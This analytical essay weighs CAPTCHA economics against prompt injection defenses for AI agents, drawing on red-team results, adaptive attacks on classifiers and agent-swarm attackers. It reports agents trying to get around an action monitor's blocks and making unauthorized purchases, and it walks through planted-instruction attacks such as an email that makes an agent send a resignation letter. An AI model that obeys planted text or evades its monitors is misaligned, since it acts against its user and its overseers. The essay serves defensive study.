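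An attacker can choose the service, so the best result matters more than the average. One service passed v3 63% of the time and charges at most $3 per thousand solutions, or 0.3 cents each. Even if it bills for failures, each pass costs less than half a cent, so v3's rejections add less than 0.2 cents.

Some of the evidence on other bots comes from Roundtable, which sells a detection product called Proof of Human. Its *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared Proof of Human with four competing products. Roundtable sent each product 150 visits, split equally among simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Proof of Human came first, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, and Turnstile was in the bottom two.

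Roundtable didn't measure how often each product flagged real people, so a product that called every visitor a bot would have scored 100%. The bots also ran with their default settings, and nobody tuned them to get past a particular product. hCaptcha's result is generous too, because the test counted a bot as caught whenever it didn't solve a challenge that hCaptcha showed it. Many agents refused to try, but Roundtable notes that most could solve the challenges easily when they tried.

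Roundtable attributes Turnstile's low rank to its reliance on device fingerprints and network data, which reveal little about an AI agent working in a real browser. reCAPTCHA v3 also uses behavioral data, but OpenAI's ChatGPT agent still got past it when filling in the sign-up form.

### What an established account changes

Ousat and colleagues also tested ready-made AI agents on a login page protected by v3. Only one, a browser extension called NanoBrowser, got through consistently. It ran in an ordinary copy of Chrome signed in to a Google account, which suggested the browser mattered more than the agent's intelligence.

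To test this, the researchers took four other agents and changed only the browser setup. Each agent used its own default browser, genuine Chrome in a private window, Chrome signed in to a new Google account, and Chrome signed in to an established account with a history of ordinary use. Each agent made 20 attempts per setup. The table shows which setups got each agent past three defenses that are normally invisible to visitors.

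| Agent | reCAPTCHA v3 | Invisible reCAPTCHA v2 | Invisible Turnstile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | Established account only | Established account only | All four |
| Skyvern | Established account only | Established account only | Any genuine Chrome |
| SeeAct | Established account only | None | Any genuine Chrome |
| OpenManus | Established account only | None | None |

On v3, every agent failed all 20 attempts in each of the first three setups, with a score of 0.1. With the established account, the same agents succeeded 18 to 20 times out of 20 and scored between 0.7 and 1.0. The few failures happened because an agent didn't finish logging in, not because v3 rejected it. A new Google account made no difference, so the important signal was the history attached to the account and browser.

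The other two defenses depended on different signals. Turnstile responded to whether the browser was genuine and to how the agent produced its clicks and typing. Invisible reCAPTCHA v2, which can fall back on an image grid, rejected two agents even with the established account. (The paper's text claims at one point that it admitted all four, but the table of results contradicts this.)

Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped much. In the invented example above, if all 100 bots had used established accounts and scored 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 would have turned away 243 people and no bots.

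Ousat and colleagues don't report how people scored with the same four setups, so it's unclear whether a person using a private window would also have received 0.1. They also tested only desktop Chrome on their own pages, and Google can change its scoring at any time.

### Spreading the cost of an identity

The paper's last experiment tests how much v3 still hinders an attacker who already has an established account. The researchers kept the browser and account fixed, paired two agents with each of four language models, and made 100 login attempts with each combination. The agents completed 710 of the 800 attempts. Every completed login scored 0.9 or higher, and none of the 90 failures came from a low score. Depending on the combination, the average attempt took between 56 seconds and almost three and a half minutes.

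Ousat and colleagues conclude that v3 added no measurable cost per attempt, but they don't report timing the same logins on a page without reCAPTCHA. Their conclusion therefore means only that v3 never stopped the agents. The researchers also already had the account. An attacker has to buy, steal or slowly build one, and the experiment doesn't estimate what that would cost.

But an attacker can reuse an account, unlike a CAPTCHA token, which works only once. The cost per pass is roughly the price of the account divided by the number of passes it lasts before Google stops trusting it, plus the cost of running the software. Suppose an established account costs $5. If it lasts for 710 passes, each costs 0.7 cents, a little more than the best solving service charges. If it lasts for 10,000, each costs 0.05 cents. If Google stops trusting it after eight, each costs more than 60 cents, and most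 spam becomes unprofitable.

So trusted identities are now scarce, rather than correct answers, and the strength of the defense depends on how often an attacker can reuse one. A site can't limit reuse by itself, because the basic v3 response contains a score, a time and the name of the action but nothing that identifies the visitor. The site therefore can't tell whether 500 sign-ups came from one Google account. Google can tell, but 800 attempts on a few test pages don't show how it would react to a much larger attack.

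A limit on reuse also does little if new identities are easy to create. In *I Am Robot* (2016), Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis studied the checkbox version of reCAPTCHA, which let trusted visitors through with one click. They found that a Google tracking cookie only nine days old was enough to qualify, even with no browsing history. Google allowed each cookie at most eight such passes a day, but the researchers could create more than 63,000 cookies a day on one computer and passed 52,000 to 60,000 checkboxes a day from a single network address.

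Google changed the system after Sivakorn and colleagues reported the flaw. Ten years later, a newly created Google account wasn't enough to get an agent past v3, so identities have probably become more expensive. But they are still for sale, and the sellers of fake Twitter accounts whom Thomas and colleagues studied in 2013 were already holding accounts for about a month before selling them.

### Tying trust to a device

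Ousat and colleagues recommend making trust harder to transfer, for example by having the maker of a phone or computer vouch for the device. An attacker who wanted more identities would then have to buy more hardware.

The QR code challenge in Fraud Defense is a step in this direction, since the visitor has to scan the code with a compatible phone. A solving service might be able to pass the code to a worker who has one, but Google could limit how many checks each phone may complete. For now, Google calls the method experimental and offers visual and audio challenges to anyone who can't use it. As long as those alternatives exist, an attacker can choose whichever is easiest.

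Tying trust to approved devices also excludes honest people. Android phones need a recent version of Google Play Services to pass the check. According to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026), phones whose owners have removed Google's software fail by default.

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced a different approach, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. According to the announcement on Business Wire, a site with good reason to think a visitor is a person would issue that visitor anonymous tokens. The visitor's browser could then show the tokens to other sites as proof that a human is involved, without revealing the person's identity. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that the group plans to submit the design for formal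 standardization.

rud.is (2026), a critical blog, predicts that attackers would respond by farming tokens, moving the abuse to the sites that issue them. Preventing this would require approved hardware again. The blog also warns that people who use Tor or less common browsers would lose access because no issuer knows them. The first objection is the problem of reusable identities in another form, and PACT's success would depend on how many tokens each person could get.

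### The privacy cost

A score's accuracy depends on the information used to compute it, so a provider has a reason to watch more of what people do, including the great majority who never cause trouble.

In April 2026 Google changed its legal role in handling this data. *Switching Google's role with reCAPTCHA from Data Controller to Data Processor* (Sheik, 2026) announced that each site would become the data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, while Google would only process it on the site's behalf. Google commits to using the data only to run reCAPTCHA and keep it effective against new threats.

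Not all the site owners who replied to the announcement were convinced. One asked how a customer could give Google instructions under a contract that Google writes and the customer can only accept. In its *reCAPTCHA* analysis, the law firm Scheja & Partners asks whether the change makes everything compliant with EU privacy law and answers "Hardly." The new terms limit what Google may do with the information, but the script still has to collect it.

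People who share less information may also face more challenges. Mozilla's *Firefox's CAPTCHA Detection* reports that 59.5% of completed checks of one type, apparently reCAPTCHA v2, needed no puzzle. In the university field study by Searles and colleagues, about 80% needed none. Firefox's privacy features could explain the difference, but so could the students' familiar campus network or the easy setting the researchers chose.

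### Agents that users have authorized

Scoring systems were built to separate people from bots, but a person can now send a browser agent to shop or fill in a form. Rijo reports that 57.4% of web page requests on Cloudflare's network in one week of June 2026 were automated. Many of these bots do nothing abusive, so a site that blocked all automation would lose search engines and some paying customers.

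The v3 results show that a score is a poor measure of permission. NanoBrowser passed because it worked inside a trusted browser, and other agents failed because their browsers had no history. Neither outcome depended on whether the account's owner had approved the login. Another agent, Perplexity's Comet, refused to submit the login forms, even though the researchers had given it a username and password for their own site.

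Honest agents can identify themselves, but this may put them at a disadvantage. If sites block agents that do so, operators have a reason to make their agents look human. Fortune (2026) points out that detection systems can count only the traffic that is declared as automated or matches a known pattern.

Fraud Defense tries to avoid this by letting a site write separate rules for agents. Zhen describes rules based on the risk score, the type of automation and the agent's identity, which an agent can declare through standards such as Web Bot Auth. A shop could then admit a known shopping assistant and still refuse an unknown script with the same score. PACT is also meant to cover agents working for a person. But Manic (2026) explains in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that it wasn't yet in use in July 2026 and doesn't cover agents that act with no person behind them.

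Even a verified identity shows only whose agent it is. If an attacker takes over a user's browser agent through prompt injection, the agent still has that user's browser, account and history, so a risk-scoring system would probably rate it as trustworthy.

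## The case that prompt injection defenses can be justified the same way

A website cannot easily tell when an attacker has taken over a visitor's browser agent, so preventing this falls mostly to the companies that build agents. Those companies sell agents that attackers can still sometimes hijack, and the best argument for doing so resembles the economic case for CAPTCHAs. A defense that lets some attacks through can still make attacking a poor use of time and money.

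### What OpenAI and Anthropic argue

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) comes close to this argument. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI writes that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to find new attacks before outsiders do, fix the weaknesses quickly, and "continuously raise the cost of exploitation".

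The comparison with scams implies a standard short of perfection. Companies let employees read email even though some will fall for a fraudulent message. OpenAI wants users to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". But its post doesn't report how often such a colleague would fall for similar tricks, so it doesn't show how close the agent is to that standard. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept the comparison in March 2026, when it described Safe Url, a defense that treats prompt injection like social engineering, the manipulation of people.

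Anthropic seems to think the remaining risk of prompt injection is acceptable for some users if they know about it. It doesn't argue from attackers' costs. In a post about browser use by its model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports a large fall in the attack success rate but adds that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". In the same post, it announced that it was opening its browser extension to everyone on its Max plan. On a help page, Anthropic tells users that the extension has classifiers guarding it "but still carries inherent risks".

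Neither company's post mentions CAPTCHAs, so the detailed comparison below is not one that OpenAI or Anthropic makes.

### How the defenses work

OpenAI describes a demonstration in which an attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across the email, follows the instructions, and sends the user's CEO a resignation letter. A developer has several chances to prevent this.

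The agent might ignore the planted instructions. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web content that contains such instructions and rewards it for recognizing them and refusing to comply. This training makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

A classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, might also catch the email. Anthropic's classifiers scan all untrusted content Claude takes in, looking for commands in places such as hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. When they flag something, the system changes how Claude behaves.

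Anthropic measured the effect of these safeguards on four models, using an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
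| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The original safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The improved safeguards also brought the weaker models close to Opus 4.5, so in this test the safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. An attacker with 100 tries would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once if the tries were independent.

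If the agent decides to send the letter anyway, a monitor can check the action. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands before they run. If it considers a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a test of whether agents try to get around these blocks. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

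The agent can also ask the user for approval. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, with instructions on when to ask, for example before making a purchase. In tests with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy reduced the rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. These tests measured the agents' own mistakes, so the policy may work less well against an attacker. It works only if the model follows it, and a planted instruction that overrides the user's request might override the policy too.

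The last defense is to find successful attacks and train the model against them. For Atlas, OpenAI built an automated attacker, a language model that learns by trial and error which planted instructions work. The attacker sends a proposed instruction to a simulator, which runs the browser agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises and retests the instruction as needed before producing a final version. OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over outsiders because they can't see the agent's full reasoning.

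OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked and uses the records to improve its monitors and other safeguards. By December 2025 it had given all Atlas users a version of the agent trained this way.

OpenAI reports that its later automated attacker, GPT-Red, found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Anthropic had written in its Opus 4.5 post that human experts consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. The two claims concern different systems and tests, but automating the search for attacks lets a developer look for weaknesses far more often.

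### The nearest CAPTCHA counterparts

Each of these defenses has a rough counterpart among the methods sites use against bots.

| Prompt injection defense | CAPTCHA counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore planted instructions | Challenge | An attacker needs a new solution for each account, but many agents can read the same planted page |
| Classifier that screens what the agent reads | Risk score | A score can draw on an account's history, while a classifier judges content that the attacker can rewrite |
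| Monitoring actions and asking the user | Secondary defenses | A site can close a spam account after 50 messages, while an agent's first harmful action may do all the damage |
| Automated attacks followed by retraining | Replacing a broken challenge | A developer can fix a weakness before outsiders find it, while reCAPTCHA changed its images after news of a break |

Most of these differences favor the attacker, but prompt injection defenses also avoid two of the main problems with CAPTCHAs.

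CAPTCHAs take up honest people's time, which is usually worth far more than an attacker pays for a solution. Training a model to ignore planted instructions takes none of the user's time, and neither does a classifier unless it flags something harmless. Confirmation requests do interrupt people, but a developer can limit them to the few actions that matter most. A prompt injection defense can therefore be worth keeping even if it deters only a few attackers, because it takes so little of the user's time.

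Attackers also can't get past a prompt injection defense just by hiring people, as they can with a CAPTCHA, because the defense is designed to detect the attack itself. A hired person could help write a more convincing instruction, but it would still have to get past the model, the classifier and the monitor.

### Success rates in recent tests

Recent models resist most planted instructions, but results vary widely between tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card, published in September 2026, reports results from two such tests. One used attacks generated by GPT-Red. The other used 1,810 attacks, covering coding, computer use and tool use, that the security company Gray Swan collected in its "arena" challenges earlier that year.

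Digital Applied (2026) reports a coding result from the system card published in June for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, compares models including Google's Gemini. PromptArmor added attacks based on real incidents to professional tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. The attacks aimed at serious harm, such as stealing data or installing ransomware.

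| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attack | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierBreach | 5 | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierBreach | 5 | 4.3% (±2.9) |
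| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierBreach | 5 | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierBreach | 5 | 10.0% (±4.2) |

The 5 in the last four rows is PromptArmor's "k=5", which presumably means five runs of each test case. The margins of error are too wide to rank all four models, but Gemini 4 Carbon did clearly better than Claude Fable 5.2. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises that its benchmark achieves high success rates, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest when they test their own models.

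Both companies have released newer models since publishing the system cards in the table. In November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic published its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra's three results range from 0.21% to 8.5%, a roughly 40-fold difference. Much of the gap comes from the number of attempts. If the 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test were independent and equally likely to succeed, 8.5% would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt.

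The models' familiarity with the attacker may explain some of the rest. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so a test that uses GPT-Red partly measures how well a model has learned to resist that attacker. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% in the GPT-Red test, or about 18-fold. In the outside test, by Gray Swan, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about threefold. The Gray Swan test is probably the better guide to how much harder the new model is for outsiders to attack.

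Models from the same company can also differ. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Sol, another model in the GPT-6 family. Its 99.99% score for direct attacks is less relevant here because those attacks come from the user, not from text planted by an outsider.

Older results show that the type of task matters too. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

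If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The measured success rate of 78.6% is about what eight independent attempts would give, so nearly every attack must have failed on some tasks. This helps the developers' case a little, because each extra attempt helps an attacker less than it would if attempts were independent.

Attack success rates are falling overall. When Anthropic first tested its browser extension in 2025, safeguards reduced the rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. The rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4%, although that test used a different attacker. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one kind of direct attack that imitates the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

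### The argument and the evidence for it

The developers' statements can be combined into an argument for releasing agents with imperfect defenses. It has four premises:

1. Most attackers are opportunists, who will give up or move on if an attack rarely works.
2. A lower success rate reduces what these attackers earn.
3. Developers can detect attacks and stop people from repeating them.
4. Useful agents cannot wait for a perfect defense.

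The claim that most attackers are opportunists has the least support. The OpenAI and Anthropic posts give no evidence about who attacks agents or what they want. In the analogous CAPTCHA market, most of the solving requests that Nguyen and colleagues logged were for spam and scams, but a few customers were after something more valuable, such as settlement money. An agent with access to a company's email could attract more such attackers.

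If the number of attempts and the payoff stay the same, a lower success rate necessarily means lower earnings. For an attacker who tries the same 15 planted instructions on everyone, a fall in the success rate from 27.0% to 8.5%, as in the Gray Swan test, cuts income by about two-thirds. The tests give good evidence that success rates have fallen, but they don't show that any attacker has given up as a result, and the case for CAPTCHAs has the same gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such rates measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

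Developers have described how they detect attacks but haven't published results. Fortune (2025) reported that when Atlas launched, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, told users the company had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly. OpenAI also says that it looks for attacks across all its users, copies the techniques it finds, and trains its models to resist them. A developer has an advantage over the owner of a single website because one fix can protect every user of an agent. The fall in the success rate of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning shows that training can make a known attack much less useful, but not how many times an attacker can use a new one before OpenAI notices.

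The claim that developers cannot wait for a perfect defense before releasing agents is partly a judgment about how useful agents are. Such a defense is probably not close, since both OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubt that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection. Waiting for one could therefore mean never releasing an agent that reads untrusted text.

But a developer can also release an agent for some tasks and not others. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic blocked Claude from financial sites and required the user's approval for purchases. OpenAI recommends using the Atlas agent without logging in to accounts whenever the task allows it. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that compares products or summarizes public web pages, where a successful attack may do little harm, and much weaker for one that can move money without the user's approval.

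## The case that the CAPTCHA precedent does not carry over

Critics of prompt injection defenses can accept that attacks on the newest agents succeed less often than before, but they doubt that a low success rate makes it safe to trust an agent with email or money. The best-known critics don't discuss CAPTCHAs, but their reasons are relevant to the comparison, because an attack on an agent can do far more damage than one on a sign-up page, and attackers write part of what the agent reads.

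### "99% is a failing grade"

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that gets through. If websites' protection against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, he argues, attackers would compromise the sites within moments. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he also gives a failing grade to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks.

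A 1% success rate for attackers means different things for a classifier and a CAPTCHA. Suppose a classifier misses 10 of 1,000 test attacks. It will usually miss the same 10 if they are sent again, so an attacker who finds one of them can send it to every user. The 1% therefore measures how hard it is to find a text that works, and reveals almost nothing about how often that text works afterward. A CAPTCHA sets a new challenge on each visit, so a program that solves 1% of them continues to fail 99% of the time. Most real agents fall between these two cases because language models behave somewhat randomly.

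The comparison with SQL injection is a little unfair, because websites can fix SQL injection completely and so have no excuse for a partial fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C starts from the premise that prompt injection has no complete fix. C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can normally repair such a program, but C thinks they can't repair a language model, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor place to use one.

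C also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins and leaks.

An essay on Schneier on Security challenges OpenAI's hope that users will trust an agent as they would a security-aware colleague. A fast-food worker has instincts, experience of other people and a manager to ask, and stops when something feels wrong. People still get fooled, as when a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. But the essay argues that current models are far more gullible, and that there will be an endless supply of new attacks that developers can block only after someone discovers them.

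The essay supports the claim about gullibility with anecdotes, and at least one experiment suggests the opposite. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into the requests for approval. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says auto mode, in which a classifier makes these decisions, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous actions. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, since they get tired and click "OK". However, the experiment measured that tiredness, not how well an alert person spots a scam.

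### Partial defenses the critics would keep

None of these critics wants developers to abandon partial defenses. David C recommends marking outside content as data, which makes attacks harder, and logging what the agent does. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed actions in the log may reveal one being developed. Logging helps less if the attacker refines the attack on their own copy of the agent. David C distrusts any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection, and also distrusts lists of forbidden phrases, because an attack can be reworded in endless ways. The essay on Schneier on Security recommends training an ordering agent narrowly on food orders and having it pass everything else to a manager.

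In June 2026, Willison described a challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. Willison took this as a sign that AI labs' training makes attacks much harder, but still advised against any system in which one injection could do irreversible damage.

In August Anthropic reported that none of 720 attacks had succeeded against three of its models in auto mode, and Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on auto mode that he claimed worked 80% of the time. A reader then pointed out, and Willison agreed, that the model had run a harmful file without detecting that it was harmful. It never followed instructions from the web page, so this wasn't a classic prompt injection. The two results don't conflict, because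 an agent can resist every planted instruction and still do what an attacker wants.

The critics' quarrel is therefore with relying on these defenses, not with keeping them.

### Twelve defenses and an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for distrusting low attack success rates. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses.

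All the attacks followed the same loop: propose a text, score how well it did, keep the best ones and revise. The team used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient-based attacker calculates from a model's internals which changes of wording would help.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that learns from repeated attempts.
- A search-based attacker has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier texts.
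- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows what the automated attackers achieved.

| How the defense works | Defenses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats instructions, or adds protective wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success against each |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
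| Screens text with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| Runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON, and Data Sentinel failed in every case |

MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on a standard benchmark, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Secrecy didn't protect MELON, since an attacker who knew nothing about it still succeeded 76% of the time. On a subset of the tasks, the search-based attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded every time. Ten of the 12 defenses bear directly on prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop users from misusing a model.

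These numbers weaken the economic argument less than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and explain that they weren't studying how hard each defense is to break. They also let the search-based attacker see how confident the classifiers were, which an outsider normally couldn't. So the paper refutes the claim that attacks almost never work, but doesn't measure how much a defense adds to an attacker's costs. Nasr and colleagues also grant that classifiers can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and the developers' argument assumes that most attackers are of this kind.

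### Why a fixed test set misleads

Many published prompt injection defenses have been judged on fixed sets of attacks written before the defense existed. This is roughly like judging a new CAPTCHA by a solver written for the old one, which would be a poor test.

Developers often train or tune a defense on similar attacks, so it can learn to spot their wording without learning what makes a text an attack. A real attacker who sees one wording fail will try another.

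Old attacks may also have stopped working for reasons unrelated to the defense. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense, so any defense tested on that model with that attack would have looked excellent.

An adaptive test can also mislead if the attacker is too weak. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a new defense and describes testing it against an automated attacker. The attacker got no signal about which of its texts were better, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this result as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

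### What happened when others repeated the test

Later studies also found that fixed tests overstate how well defenses work, but most found a smaller gap. Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses with an attacker that could revise its attacks over six rounds but saw only whether each one had worked. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0% with the adaptive one. Against Protect AI, it rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack with the best adaptive one for each of several defenses on another small model. The average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

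These results also partly support the developers. With no defense, the adaptive attacker in the AutoDojo test succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard cut its success by almost half and Protect AI by about 70%. A spammer who had to make two or three times as many attempts might well give up. But agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks with these filters, which removed harmless text that the agents needed. The claim that prompt injection defenses barely inconvenience honest users doesn't hold for these two.

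The defenses that held up best limit what an agent may do, however persuasive the text it reads. In the AutoDojo test, the adaptive attacker succeeded 7.7% of the time against one of them, Progent. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that a handmade adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They used one weak model and one attack template, and warn that nobody has yet tested this kind of defense as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested the other defenses.

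The newest study suggests that even the best models are still vulnerable. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that fixed attacks stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that attacks collected from human competitors now succeed less than 1% of the time against some of them. The team, at Google DeepMind, therefore built a stronger attacker, in which sixteen AI agents shared notes and tried up to 320 attacks between them on each of 100 scenarios.

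Attacking agents powered by Gemini 4 Argon broke Gemini 4 Argon itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. If the chance of success per attempt had stayed constant, the second figure would have been only about 26%, so the attackers were probably learning as they went. Agents powered by weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded against the same target within 150 attempts. A developer who had tested only with those weaker attackers would have concluded that the model was nearly immune.

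The 34% isn't an estimate of real danger, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defenses outside the model and planted instructions to take irrelevant, mostly harmless actions. A model might have refused to take a harmful one.

### A cheap account against the user's own authority

The most obvious difference is that a sign-up CAPTCHA usually protects a free account worth a few cents at most, while a prompt injection defense protects an agent that acts with its user's authority. For this reason, Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection in such agents "an authorization problem, not a content problem".

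CAPTCHAs also protect valuable things, as defenders of the comparison can point out. People have used solving services to buy concert tickets and claim settlement money, and many login pages have a CAPTCHA. But the CAPTCHA is not the only protection in any of these cases. Someone who gets past it still has to enter the right password, pay for the ticket, or file a claim that an administrator can reject.

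This reply helps the developers only if their agents have a similar second line of defense. Some agents do; for example, they must get approval before making a purchase. But if an agent can forward any message in a mailbox without asking, its resistance to planted text may be the only protection for the mail, and CAPTCHAs offer no precedent for relying on that alone.

### One more bot against a trusted insider

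A failed CAPTCHA lets in one more bot with the privileges of any new visitor, whereas a failed prompt injection defense lets an attacker direct a system the user trusts. A site that chooses a weak CAPTCHA also has to deal with much of the spam itself, but when an agent's defenses fail, the user loses the data even though the developer chose the defenses.

The user may not notice a successful prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which an attack generally counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, an assistant asked to check for urgent email marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every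 model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept pace with attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. The participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this.

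The difference between a bot and an insider is also less sharp than it seems. A bot that gets past a login CAPTCHA and guesses the password acts with the victim's authority, as a hijacked agent does, and can read the same mail. Companies also give employees wide authority knowing that some will fall for a scam. In both cases, though, companies add protections that assume an attacker will eventually get in, such as alerts about unfamiliar devices or a second signature on large payments.

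### Who has to solve the recognition problem

Motoyama and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that CAPTCHAs reverse the usual roles in computer security. Usually an attacker, such as a virus writer or spammer, produces new material and the defender has to recognize it, which is almost always harder. With a CAPTCHA, the site produces the puzzle and the attacker has to recognize what it shows.

One example is Xrumer, a $540 program for posting spam on web forums. A version released in October 2008 could solve the standard CAPTCHAs of several major forum programs. The makers of the forum software changed their puzzles, and by 2010 Xrumer could solve the standard CAPTCHA of only one major forum program. By then, Xrumer's author had added support for human solving services.

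With prompt injection, the attacker again has the easier task of writing the text, while the model or classifier has to recognize it among everything else the agent reads. Nasr and colleagues found that many texts that got past classifiers weren't obviously harmful, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate text much more often.

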